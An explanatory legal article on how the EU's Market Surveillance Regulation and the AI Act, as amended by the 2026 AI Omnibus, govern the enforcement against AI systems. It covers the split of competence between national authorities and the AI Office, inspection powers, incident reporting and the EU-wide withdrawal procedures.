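# Market surveillance under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 and the enforcement of the EU AI Act

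## How product-safety law came to apply to AI systems, and what can be enforced now

Market surveillance means checking products already on sale and acting against those that break the rules or endanger people. National authorities in Europe do this for toys, batteries, radios and most other non-food goods under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the Market Surveillance Regulation. Since 2 August 2026 the same law has applied to artificial intelligence. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets the EU's rules for AI systems. It relies on the Market Surveillance Regulation to enforce them and adds some powers and procedures of its own. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act and postponed its heaviest duties. Authorities therefore already have powers over AI, but many of the rules they will have to enforce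 do not yet apply.

### The maker vouches first

The EU does not license most products before sale. The law sets out what a product must achieve, and the manufacturer must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the product achieves it. Often the manufacturer does this alone, by running tests and compiling a technical file. For some products, a notified body, an independent assessor that a Member State has approved, must take part. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets EU rules, not an official approval. Much of this system relies on harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

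Authorities check products after they reach the market, and they do so infrequently. In 2024 they checked 102 products per million inhabitants, up from 82 the year before, according to Commission figures cited in *European product act*, a research briefing for the European Parliament (Ashton, 2026). The Commission called market surveillance "insufficient".

The AI Act follows this pattern, as Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, explain. In the manufacturer's place stands the provider, who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system in a professional capacity, such as a bank or an employer. The strictest requirements fall on high-risk AI systems, and a system can become high-risk in two ways:

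- Its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive purposes. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples.
- It is a safety component of a product under one of the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. Under the AI Omnibus, AI that only adds convenience or improves performance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

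Providers assess their own systems for nearly all the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and only biometric systems can need an outside assessor. A market surveillance authority may well be the first outsider to read the technical file for CV-sorting software, for example. *Market surveillance*, a page by the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes how the authority examines samples of AI products and their documentation, follows up complaints, and imposes measures when it finds a breach.

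The harshest of those measures are withdrawal and recall. Withdrawal stops a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. Under the Market Surveillance Regulation, a recall aims to get back a product that end users already have. Article 3(16) of the AI Act widens the term for AI systems to include taking a system out of service or disabling its use.

### How the two laws join

The present model dates from 2008, when the EU adopted a package called the New Legislative Framework. In that package, Decision 768/2008 supplied model clauses for individual product laws, and Regulation 765/2008 covered the accreditation of testing bodies and market surveillance. In 2019 the EU deleted the market surveillance provisions, Articles 15 to 29, from Regulation 765/2008 and replaced them with a separate law, the Market Surveillance Regulation. It has applied since 16 July 2021, except for its provisions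 on the Union Product Compliance Network, the forum where national authorities and the Commission coordinate, which have applied since 1 January 2021. According to *EU product rules overhaul*, a note by the law firm CMS, the New Legislative Framework governs CE marking and conformity assessment, while the 2019 regulation governs enforcement for non-food products.

An annex to the Market Surveillance Regulation lists the product laws it serves, beginning with a 1969 directive on crystal glass. The AI Act is not added to that list. Instead, Article 74(1) of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*, applies the regulation to AI systems and gives two of its terms a broader meaning. "Product" includes every AI system within the scope of the Act, and "economic operator" includes every operator under the Act: provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative,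 importer and distributor.

The AI Act departs from ordinary product law by including deployers. Under ordinary product law, a factory that buys a machine is a professional end user, one of the people the rules protect. Under the AI Act, an employer that buys a hiring tool is a deployer, so an authority can address demands and orders to it as well as to the company that built the tool. The general law still doesn't apply where a more specific provision covers the same matter, and the AI Act has several such provisions.

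Within the Commission, DG GROW, the department for the internal market and industry, is responsible for product law. It ran the consultation on revising the New Legislative Framework (LexisNexis, *Commission launches consultation on New Legislative Framework revision*). The AI Office, which is part of the digital policy department, DG CONNECT, is responsible for the AI Act. It supervises general-purpose AI models and, since the AI Omnibus, certain AI systems.

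The general product rules may soon change. The Commission planned a reform, the "European product act", for the third quarter of 2026, and Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) described a draft in September with centralised enforcement and a market surveillance fee. Pressure for the reform comes from cheap parcels bought online, not from AI. Ashton cites 4.6 billion low-value consignments entering the EU in 2024. But because Article 74 of the AI Act applies the general market surveillance powers to AI systems, the reform could also change how authorities police them.

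### Where rules for goods fit software badly

Product law focuses on the placing on the market, the moment when a product first becomes available in the EU. Ashton notes that this focus already causes problems for repaired or recycled goods. The problems are greater for AI because a provider can change a system every week after that moment, so the version an inspector tested in March may no longer exist in April.

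The enforcement powers were also designed for physical products. Under the Market Surveillance Regulation, authorities can buy samples under a cover identity, take them apart, enter premises, and ask customs to hold a shipment. The only software it expressly lets them demand access to is software embedded in a device. When an AI system runs in a data centre abroad and users reach it through a browser, there is no shipment for customs to hold. The nearest equivalent is the power to have content removed from a website or, if that fails, to have access to the site restricted. Authorities may use this power only against a serious risk when nothing else works. Article 74(5) of the AI Act partly fills the gap by letting authorities inspect, and acquire and test samples, remotely.

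Software is sometimes easier to correct or withdraw than a physical product. A manufacturer recalling a toaster has to find the people who bought it, whereas a provider that runs its AI system as an online service can correct it for every user at once, or switch it off. The provider does not have the same control over copies that customers have downloaded and run themselves.

Lewis and colleagues identify three difficulties that remote inspection cannot solve. First, product law is designed for products with a specific purpose, and for that reason general-purpose AI nearly escaped regulation until the legislature added separate rules for it. Second, product law developed to protect health and safety, while the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. A laboratory can measure the lead in a toy against a limit, but whether a hiring tool discriminates depends on who applies, what the employer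 does with the score and which legal test applies. It is unclear how far product inspectors are to judge such things themselves. Third, product law is organised by sector, while AI is used across sectors. In Ireland, they counted ten agencies and departments handling market surveillance for the 20 product laws in Annex I, and nine more bodies protecting fundamental rights.

### What binds today

The AI Omnibus rewrote much of the AI Act's timetable. As of early December 2026 the first three rows below are in force.

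| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight prohibited practices, among them social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in education, and untargeted scraping of facial images |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 74 and the surveillance powers it brings in; transparency duties, including the machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by systems new to the market |
| 2 December 2026 | Two further prohibitions, on AI that produces intimate material of a person without consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
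| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

For its first eighteen months, then, the ban on the eight practices was binding law without Article 74 behind it.

The prohibitions of December 2026, which the European Commission counts as a single ninth practice, treat providers and deployers differently. A provider breaks them by supplying a system intended to make such material. It also breaks them if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards both to prevent that result and to correct misuse that comes to light. A deployer breaks them only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. The duty to correct misuse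 continues after the sale, and in that respect it suits software better than most product law does.

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act include telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and disclosing deepfakes. Providers of generative systems already on the market had a four-month grace period, which ended on 2 December 2026, for marking synthetic audio, images, video and text.

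The AI Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. It must also decide by 2 August 2027 which high-risk duties to limit for other Annex I products whose own laws already protect people equally well, so the exact content of the 2028 duties remains open.

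### Why the high-risk duties slipped

Annex III systems originally had to comply from 2 August 2026 and Annex I systems a year later. The AI Omnibus delayed the first date by sixteen months and the second by twelve. The legislature's main reasons, given in the recitals, were that the standards, common specifications and guidance companies need were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. It reasoned that without a delay, the cost of compliance would have risen unjustifiably.

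The argument about standards carries weight where providers assess their own systems. Without a standard, each provider has to decide alone what "appropriate" accuracy or human oversight means, and an inspector who disagrees has no agreed measure to apply. The argument about authorities reflects poorly on the Member States, which were late in setting them up. The new dates are also fixed, and although the Commission "should ensure" that the supporting measures arrive in time, nothing in the timetable stops the duties from applying if the standards are late again.

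### The exemption for older systems

Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Under the AI Omnibus, a provider that lawfully supplied even one unit before that date may keep selling units of the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design stays the same.

Suppose a CV-sorting program first went on sale in 2026 and uses a machine-learning model to rank applicants by how closely their CVs match the job advertisement. Under the exemption, the provider can still sell it to new customers in 2029. But if the provider rebuilds the program in 2028 around a model trained on past hiring decisions, the exemption should end, because the program now ranks applicants by how much they resemble the people whom employers chose before, and it can absorb the biases in those choices.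 The provider would then have to meet all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including a conformity assessment. A new colour scheme would not end the exemption. The law gives little guidance on whether the routine retraining and model upgrades that AI companies carry out all the time would end it. Recital 177 of the AI Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", but the definition of that term refers to what the provider foresaw in its initial conformity assessment, which an older system never had.

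The exemption gives providers a reason to release a first unit before the deadline and then leave the design unchanged, even though the software may need improving. It does not cover the prohibited practices, and it ends in 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

### Dangerous systems before the high-risk dates

Authorities can act against a dangerous AI system before December 2027. Article 16 of the Market Surveillance Regulation requires them to take measures either when a product breaks the applicable rules or when, in foreseeable use, it "is liable to compromise the health or safety of users". If a home-repair chatbot keeps giving users advice to work on live wiring, an authority can order the provider to correct it even though no high-risk requirement applies. If the risk is serious and no other measure would remove it, Article 19 requires the authority to have the product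 withdrawn or recalled, or to prohibit its supply.

These powers are harder to use against harm to rights. A hiring tool that marks down women does not threaten its users' health, so an authority cannot act against it on that ground in Article 16. Article 19 could apply, because the regulation's definition of risk includes other public interests protected by the applicable product law, and the AI Act protects fundamental rights. But the authority would have to show that the risk is serious. The AI Act also has its own procedure for systems presenting a risk, in Article 79.

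Under Article 111(2), the AI Act applies to the operators of older high-risk systems "only if" the design changes later, with an exception for the prohibitions. Read literally, this would also put a hiring tool now on sale beyond the reach of Article 74 and the surveillance powers that come with it. The recital on the exemption suggests a narrower reading, in which older systems are spared additional obligations, requirements and certification, but authorities can still act if one turns out to be dangerous. The narrower reading seems better, though a provider facing a recall would have good reason to argue for the literal one. The question matters less for AI inside a toy or another product whose own law is on the Market Surveillance Regulation's list, because that regulation applies there independently of the AI Act.

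## Which authority is responsible and what it can demand

A complaint about an AI system may belong with a medical-device inspectorate, a bank supervisor, a data protection authority or the AI Office in Brussels. The choice depends on who built the system and the model inside it, what the system does, and who uses it. The rules are in Articles 74 and 75 of the AI Act, and they are easiest to apply as a series of questions:

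1. Did one company develop both the system and the general-purpose AI model it runs on, or does the system form part of a very large online platform or search engine? Then the AI Office is responsible, with four exceptions.
2. Is the system high-risk because of its role in a product under one of the laws in Section A of Annex I? Then the authority that already checks that kind of product is responsible.
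3. Does a regulated financial institution supply or use the high-risk system in direct connection with its financial services? Then the national financial supervisor is responsible.
4. Does the high-risk system serve law enforcement, migration and border control, the courts or elections? Then a data protection authority is responsible, or another body that meets the same conditions of independence.
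5. Does an EU institution or agency supply or use the system? Then the European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible, except for the Court of Justice when it acts as a court.
6. If every answer is no, the case goes to the general market surveillance authority of the Member State.

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and developers can build it into many different systems. The platforms and search engines in the first question are those the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, because at least 45 million people in the EU use them each month. According to the recitals of the AI Omnibus, the European Data Protection Supervisor remains responsible for EU institutions' systems even where the first question would point to the AI Office.

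### The AI Office's share

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75* makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for the systems in the first question. It treats companies in the same corporate group as one, so a developer cannot avoid the AI Office by putting its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another. The four exceptions leave these systems with national authorities:

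- AI in products under the laws in Annex I
- AI in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and electricity supply
- systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)"
- AI for the administration of justice

The exception for police, border authorities and banks appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to Article 74(6), which deals only with financial institutions, so read literally it never covers a police force, even though it names law enforcement authorities. The legislature probably also meant to refer to Article 74(8), which deals with policing and borders. The error may never matter, because few police forces train general-purpose models.

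None of the exceptions applies to AI in a very large platform or search engine. But for both types of system, the AI Office supervises a deployer only if that deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. National authorities supervise any other business that uses the system.

### What moving machinery changed

Under the original AI Act, machinery inspectors would have enforced the Act's high-risk rules for AI in industrial robots. The AI Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, so Article 74 no longer applies to high-risk AI in machines. The inspectors still check the robots, but under machinery law and the Market Surveillance Regulation.

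The Commission must add requirements to machinery law that reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its duties on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring and incident reporting. Article 74, which gives authorities an express right to training data and source code, is not among the provisions to be reflected. Machinery inspectors will therefore lack that right and will have to rely on their general power to demand technical data and access to embedded software. The AI Office cannot act in their place, because the exception for products covers both sections of Annex I.

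### Four cases

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a system that it developed itself. Credit scoring is a high-risk use and lending is a financial service, so the bank supervisor is responsible, even if the bank also trained the underlying model. If the bank buys the system from a technology company that built both the system and its model, the exception for financial institutions does not apply, because it covers only systems that they provide themselves. The AI Office then supervises the technology company, and the bank supervisor supervises the bank's use of the system.

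It is less clear which authority checks the software the same bank uses to sort job applications. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025) point out in *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market* that a recital puts all AI that regulated institutions provide or use under the financial supervisor, whereas Article 74(6) requires a direct connection with financial services. Hiring is not a financial service, and a recital cannot override an article, so the general authority seems the better answer. A Member State can avoid the problem by naming a different authority for financial institutions, provided it ensures coordination.

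Software that looks for tumours in medical scans is high-risk under Annex I if medical-device law requires an outside assessment of it. The medical-device authority is then responsible, even if the manufacturer built its own general-purpose model. Member States may appoint another authority "in appropriate circumstances", but Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou note that the Act does not explain this phrase.

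The AI Office is responsible for a chatbot provided by the company that made its model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. A shop that uses the chatbot to answer customers is a deployer, and the national authority supervises it. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk becomes its provider. An employer that uses the chatbot to rank job applicants would therefore be the provider of a system that runs on another company's model, and the national authority would probably be responsible for that system.

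That result depends on whether the chatbot's maker ruled out such uses. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft Commission guidelines under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer is not enough if the same materials show that such uses are feasible. If the exclusion fails, the maker is itself the provider of a high-risk system, and the AI Office supervises it.

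The last case is a recruitment tool that a small firm has built on another company's model. The general national authority supervises the firm and the employers that use the tool, while the AI Office supervises only the model. If the model's developer bought the firm, the AI Office would probably take over supervision of the tool, even if the software stayed the same.

### The general powers, applied to software

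Article 14(4) of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation lists the minimum powers that every Member State must give its authorities. A Member State may let an authority use a power directly, through another public body, or only with a court's approval. The same inspection may therefore need a judge's permission in one country but not in another. In every case, the authority must act in proportion to the actual or potential harm.

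**Documents and data.** An authority can require any operator to hand over technical specifications, data and information on compliance, in any format and wherever the operator stores them, even on a server in another country. For an AI system, this can include test results, logs and records of past versions. The authority can also ask about the supply chain and about other products with the same technical characteristics. For example, if a CV-sorting program is faulty, the authority can ask which of the company's other programs use the same component.

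**Inspections.** Authorities can enter business premises unannounced. There may be little to see at a software company, but inspectors can look for evidence missing from its technical file, such as internal reports of a fault.

An authority can acquire samples under a cover identity. For an online service, this could mean opening an account under an assumed name and submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. The cover identity matters more here than for a physical product, because the provider could serve a different version of its software to an account it knows belongs to an inspector. There is also no physical sample to keep, so the authority has to save the inputs, the outputs, the date and any version number.

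Inspectors can reverse-engineer a sample, which means taking it apart to see how it works. They can examine the files of a program that runs on their own computers, but if a service runs on the provider's servers, they can only send it inputs and infer from the answers how it behaves. That may be enough to show that a tool discriminates, but it will often not show why.

**Limits on online access.** As a last resort, an authority can have online content removed, have access restricted, or require a warning to users instead. This power covers apps as well as websites. Gardhouse and colleagues read it as also reaching APIs, the connections through which other companies' software calls an AI system. This would make the power far more effective, because many businesses use a provider's system only through an API. But cutting off an API would also disable every product that depends on it, so an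 authority would struggle to show that the measure was proportionate.

### Remote checks, training data and source code

The AI Act adds three powers. One, in Article 74(5), is to inspect and take samples remotely. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou take "remotely" to mean that inspectors need not be in the same country as the operator, but they found no explanation of the term in the Act or its recitals, and the AI Omnibus did not add one. It is therefore uncertain whether an inspector may use this power to demand, for instance, a login to a provider's internal systems.

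Article 74(12) gives authorities full access to the documentation of high-risk systems and to the data used to develop them. This includes the data the system learned from (training data), the data the developer used to adjust it (validation data) and the data the developer used to check the result (testing data). Providers may have to give remote access to the data, subject to security safeguards. With this access, an authority could check whether a recruitment tool learned from ten years of decisions by managers who mostly hired men. But the data may no longer exist. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou cite critics of the draft Act who warned of this and added that keeping personal data for inspectors could conflict with data protection law, which requires companies to keep as little as possible.

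Source code, the instructions that programmers write, has stronger protection. The authority must give reasons for its request, and Article 74(13), as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, sets two conditions that must both hold:

- The authority needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
- Tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

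The conditions protect trade secrets, but source code may be the wrong thing to ask for. In a machine-learning system, the code mostly describes how to train and run the model, while the model's behaviour comes from its parameters, the numbers set during training. Annex VII of the AI Act expressly lets a notified body request the trained model and its parameters, but Article 74(13) mentions only source code. An authority could argue that parameters are technical "data" under Article 14 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, and a provider could reply that legislators would have named parameters in Article 74(13) if they had meant to include them.

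The powers over development data and source code also apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply before December 2027. Until then, authorities depend on their general powers.

### Getting information about someone else's model

When an authority investigates the recruitment tool, the firm may be unable to answer its questions. If the tool ranks women lower, the cause may lie in the model, and the firm may not know how the model's developer trained or tested it.

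Article 75(3) lets an authority send the AI Office a reasoned request for the information, but only when it is investigating a high-risk system and has made all appropriate efforts to obtain the information itself. The AI Office enforces access and must supply the information within 30 days, but it can limit its answer to what it "considers to be relevant". The rules on assistance between national authorities also apply, with the necessary changes, and they let an authority refuse a request that would substantially impair its own work. If the AI Office can refuse on the same ground, which seems likely, a staff shortage there could delay a national investigation.

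A national authority that suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises cannot pursue that company itself under the AI Act. Instead, it sends a request through its country's single point of contact, naming the company and setting out the facts, the rules in question and its reasons for suspicion. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months. In its reply, the AI Office need only say whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, why. Article 75 sets no deadline for any investigation that follows and has no faster track for urgent cases.

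### How the AI Office investigates

The AI Office has the general powers of a national authority over the systems it supervises, and Articles 75a to 75d set out its procedure. It can act on its own initiative or after a complaint. When it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it can open an investigation and must notify the company. It may gather information before opening the investigation.

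The AI Office can ask a company for information by simple request or by decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. A decision is binding, and the company can challenge it before the Court of Justice of the EU. The AI Office can also order a company to preserve documents, provide access to its AI system and explain how the system works. It can do so whether or not the system is high-risk, whereas the AI Act's powers over training data and source code apply only to high-risk systems.

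During an inspection, Commission officials can enter premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They must tell the national authority beforehand. If the company obstructs them, the national authority has to help, with the police if necessary, because the officials cannot use force themselves.

Where national law requires a court's permission for an inspection, the AI Office must apply for it. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive and can ask why the AI Office suspects a breach. The judge cannot demand the case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the AI Office's decision is lawful.

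A company can offer commitments to end a case early, for example to add a safeguard by a certain date. If the AI Office accepts them, it makes them binding and closes the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the decision rested on incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

If there is no settlement, the AI Office sends the company its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering. The company has a right to be heard and to see the file, apart from confidential and internal documents. The AI Office can then find a breach, order the company to comply within a reasonable period and impose a fine. Before it restricts, withdraws or recalls a system in a national market, it must notify that country's authority.

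To force a company to cooperate or comply, the AI Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with annual worldwide turnover of €10 billion, that is about €1.4 million a day. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase fines and periodic penalties.

### The argument over central supervision

The European Union gives its reasons for central supervision in the recitals of the AI Omnibus. The Commission already has sole responsibility for the rules on general-purpose models, and it enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms. Putting it in charge of the related AI systems too should make supervision more coherent. The recitals add that platforms on this scale can cause "complex and large societal harms". The argument is convincing for a chatbot whose maker also built the model, because a fault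 in its answers may come from the chatbot or the model, and one office can examine both.

It is less convincing for platforms. Under the same recitals, officials may use information from an AI Act case in a Digital Services Act case, or the reverse, only if the company agrees, so two Commission teams looking into the same feature may each have to request the same documents.

Under the same recitals, responsibility should stay with national authorities where specialised sectoral supervision exists. A medical-device inspector, for example, may understand better than a model specialist in Brussels what a missed tumour means for a patient. The division of responsibilities was still unsettled when Parliament and Council began negotiating in March 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The provisional agreement of 7 May combined a clearer role for the AI Office with a list of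 exceptions, as summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026).

Gardhouse and colleagues object that the AI Office may not have enough staff. It reportedly had 125 employees in late 2025, across six units, and only some of them work on enforcement. Its senior technical staff earn the equivalent of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models called for 200 people to implement the AI Act, half of them in the safety unit. The AI Omnibus promises the AI Office "adequate resources" but gives no figure. National authorities would not necessarily do better, since they compete for the same specialists, whose scarcity is, if anything, a reason to put them in one place.

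Their more fundamental criticism concerns AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. The recruitment tool could be an agent that searches for candidates, writes to them and arranges interviews. One company might supply the model, another the agent and a third the calendar software, while an employer decides what the agent may do. If the agent wrongly rejects a group of applicants, the cause may lie in how these parts interact. The AI Office can question the model's developer, and the national authority can question the agent's provider and the employer. The maker of the calendar software may be neither a model provider nor a system provider, in which case the Act affects it mainly through its contracts with the others. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that dividing oversight this way can delay intervention and leave nobody with a complete view of the risk.

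One proposed first step is for the AI Office or another central body to pool the information that companies already supply under the AI Act. Member States could accept this without giving up their enforcement powers. But pooling would help only with what companies already report, and much of that describes a system before it goes on sale. An agent may cause harm only later, when an employer connects it to new tools, and the authority would still have to obtain records of that use from the employer.

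## From a suspicion to a withdrawal across the EU

A market surveillance authority can learn about a faulty AI system from a complaint, from the provider's incident report or from its own checks. The procedures it then uses closely follow older product law but add shorter deadlines for prohibited practices. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Omnibus left these procedures almost unchanged.

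### Complaints

Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to the authority if they have grounds to think someone has broken the AI Act. The complainant need not have suffered harm, so a trade union or a competitor can complain. The authority must take the complaint into account and have a procedure for following it up, but it has no deadline for answering and doesn't have to open a case.

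The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, gave people affected by an AI system no way to push a passive authority into acting. Only those with duties under the Act could challenge an authority's decision. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) contrasts this with data protection law, under which people can complain to a regulator and take the regulator to court.

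The final Act only partly meets this criticism. Someone whose complaint the authority ignores must still rely on national law to challenge the authority. Article 110 extends the EU's system of representative actions to breaches of the AI Act, so consumer organisations can sue on behalf of a group. That may help borrowers more than job applicants, who are not obviously consumers. Ho-Dac (2024), in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*, describes the final Act as a system of public enforcement that leaves private claims to other laws.

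Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also doubted that product inspectors were suited to the work. Under the draft, inspectors were expected to look for synthetic content on social networks and scrutinise algorithms in the welfare state. The Commission estimated that enforcement would take between 1 and 25 extra full-time staff at national level, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius considered dangerously optimistic. They added that market surveillance authorities, unlike data protection authorities, need not be independent of government.

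The final Act requires that kind of independence only of the authorities that oversee AI in policing, border control, the courts and elections. Other authorities must act "independently, impartially and without bias" under the Market Surveillance Regulation, but they can still be part of a ministry. This can create a conflict of interest when they investigate a system that belongs to the government.

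### Incident reports and own checks

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they occur. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it finds that its system caused the incident or probably did. The latest dates run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

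- 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", broadly one that harms people in several Member States
- 10 days for a death, where a suspected link is enough
- 15 days for anything else

The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, but it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Developers usually want to patch a fault at once, and the patch could destroy the evidence.

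Providers have to report only breaches of fundamental rights if their AI is in a medical device, or if it is an Annex III system and they already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take "appropriate measures". Companies normally have a right to at least 10 working days to respond before an authority acts against them, so the authority must rely on the exception for urgent cases to order a withdrawal within the seven days. It may also decide to take no measures, because Article 73 requires it to notify the Commission of every serious incident whether or not it has acted.

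artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the reporting duty applies. In practice, the duty has little effect until the high-risk rules start in December 2027. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance by 2 August 2025 but published only a draft on 26 September, announced in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Comments closed on 7 November 2025, according to Latham & Watkins.

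DLA Piper (2025) reported that industry had criticised the definition of a serious incident as vague. The problem is probably worst for fundamental rights. A power cut starts at a particular minute, but a hiring tool that slightly favours men may discriminate across thousands of decisions, so it is hard to say on which day its provider became "aware".

Authorities can also start a case themselves. They must choose what to check according to risk, taking into account known hazards, a company's record, complaints and media reports. If the documents on a high-risk system are not enough to determine whether it violates fundamental rights, an equality body or similar institution can ask the authority to organise tests.

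### From evaluation to order

The main procedure, in Article 79, begins when an authority has "sufficient reason" to think that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the definition of risk, which comes from the Market Surveillance Regulation, the potential harm must go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose and foreseeable use, so it is not enough for the authority to show that a system can make mistakes.

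The authority then evaluates the system against all the AI Act requirements that apply to it, with particular attention to vulnerable groups. If it identifies a risk to fundamental rights, it must inform the national bodies that protect those rights and cooperate with them. The Act sets no deadline for the evaluation.

If the authority finds a breach, it must hear the company before ordering anything. Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation gives the company at least 10 working days to respond. In an urgent case the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. The authority must state the exact grounds for every order and tell the company how and by when it can appeal.

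The order requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if the product's own law sets a shorter limit. A company can switch off a feature or add a missing notice in that time. It probably can't collect better data, retrain a model, test it and rewrite the technical file, so it may have to take the system off the market while it works on a correction. Its duty to correct covers every affected system it has supplied in the EU, not only those in the country that issued the order.

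If the company does not do enough to correct the problem, the authority must provisionally restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system on its national market. The authority notifies the Commission and the other Member States, describing the system, the breach, the risk and the company's arguments. It also states whether the cause is a prohibited practice, a failure to meet the high-risk requirements, a breach of the transparency duties or a defect in a standard.

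### How other countries become bound

Other Member States and the Commission then have time to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified, and authorities across the EU must restrict the system without undue delay.

Other authorities can rely on the first country's findings even sooner. Under Article 11(9) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, they must presume that a product breaks the rules once one authority has decided that it does, unless an authority in another country has investigated and concluded the opposite. They can also use the first authority's evidence without further formalities, so they do not have to repeat its tests.

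The Union safeguard procedure in Article 81 starts when there is an objection to the measure or the Commission considers it contrary to EU law. The Commission consults the authority and the company, evaluates the measure and decides whether it is justified. Its deadline runs from the original notification, not from the objection, so a late objection can leave it only half the time to decide.

| Step | Ordinary case | Prohibited practice |
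|---|---|---|
| Company's time to respond | At least 10 working days, unless urgent | Same |
| Company's time to comply | At most 15 working days | Same |
| Time for objections | 3 months from receipt of the notification | 30 days |
| Commission's decision | 6 months from the notification | 60 days |

If the Commission upholds the measure, every Member State must restrict the system, for example by withdrawing it from its market. If the Commission rejects the measure, the Member State that imposed it must lift it. Article 81 does not suspend the measure while the Commission decides, and it sets no consequence for a late decision.

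If a system does not comply because a harmonised standard is flawed, the Commission must also use the procedure for objecting to standards, which can end the presumption of compliance. A provider that followed the standard in good faith still loses access to the market.

### When another route applies

An authority that finds a breach but cannot show a risk can still act under Article 16 of the Market Surveillance Regulation and set an appropriate deadline. Article 19 covers serious risks, which call for rapid intervention even if the harm will appear only later. The authority must base its decision on a risk assessment, and a risk does not count as serious just because a safer competing product exists. If the case has effects beyond the authority's own country, it must immediately alert the Commission through RAPEX, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products. Under Article 20, companies'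 voluntary recalls of such products also go into the system.

**Systems declared not high-risk.** The provider of a system listed in Annex III can avoid the high-risk rules by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Ho-Dac questions whether providers needed so much latitude. Under Article 80, an authority that disagrees can reclassify the system and order the provider to comply. The 15-day limit does not apply at this stage, which is sensible because the provider may need to carry out a full conformity assessment. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules faces a fine even if it then complies.

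A high-risk AI system can comply with the AI Act and still be dangerous. For example, a tool might meet every accuracy requirement while most of its few errors fall on one small group. Article 82 lets the market surveillance authority require changes in such cases, after consulting the bodies that protect fundamental rights. The Commission reviews every such measure, even if no country objects, but has no fixed deadline.

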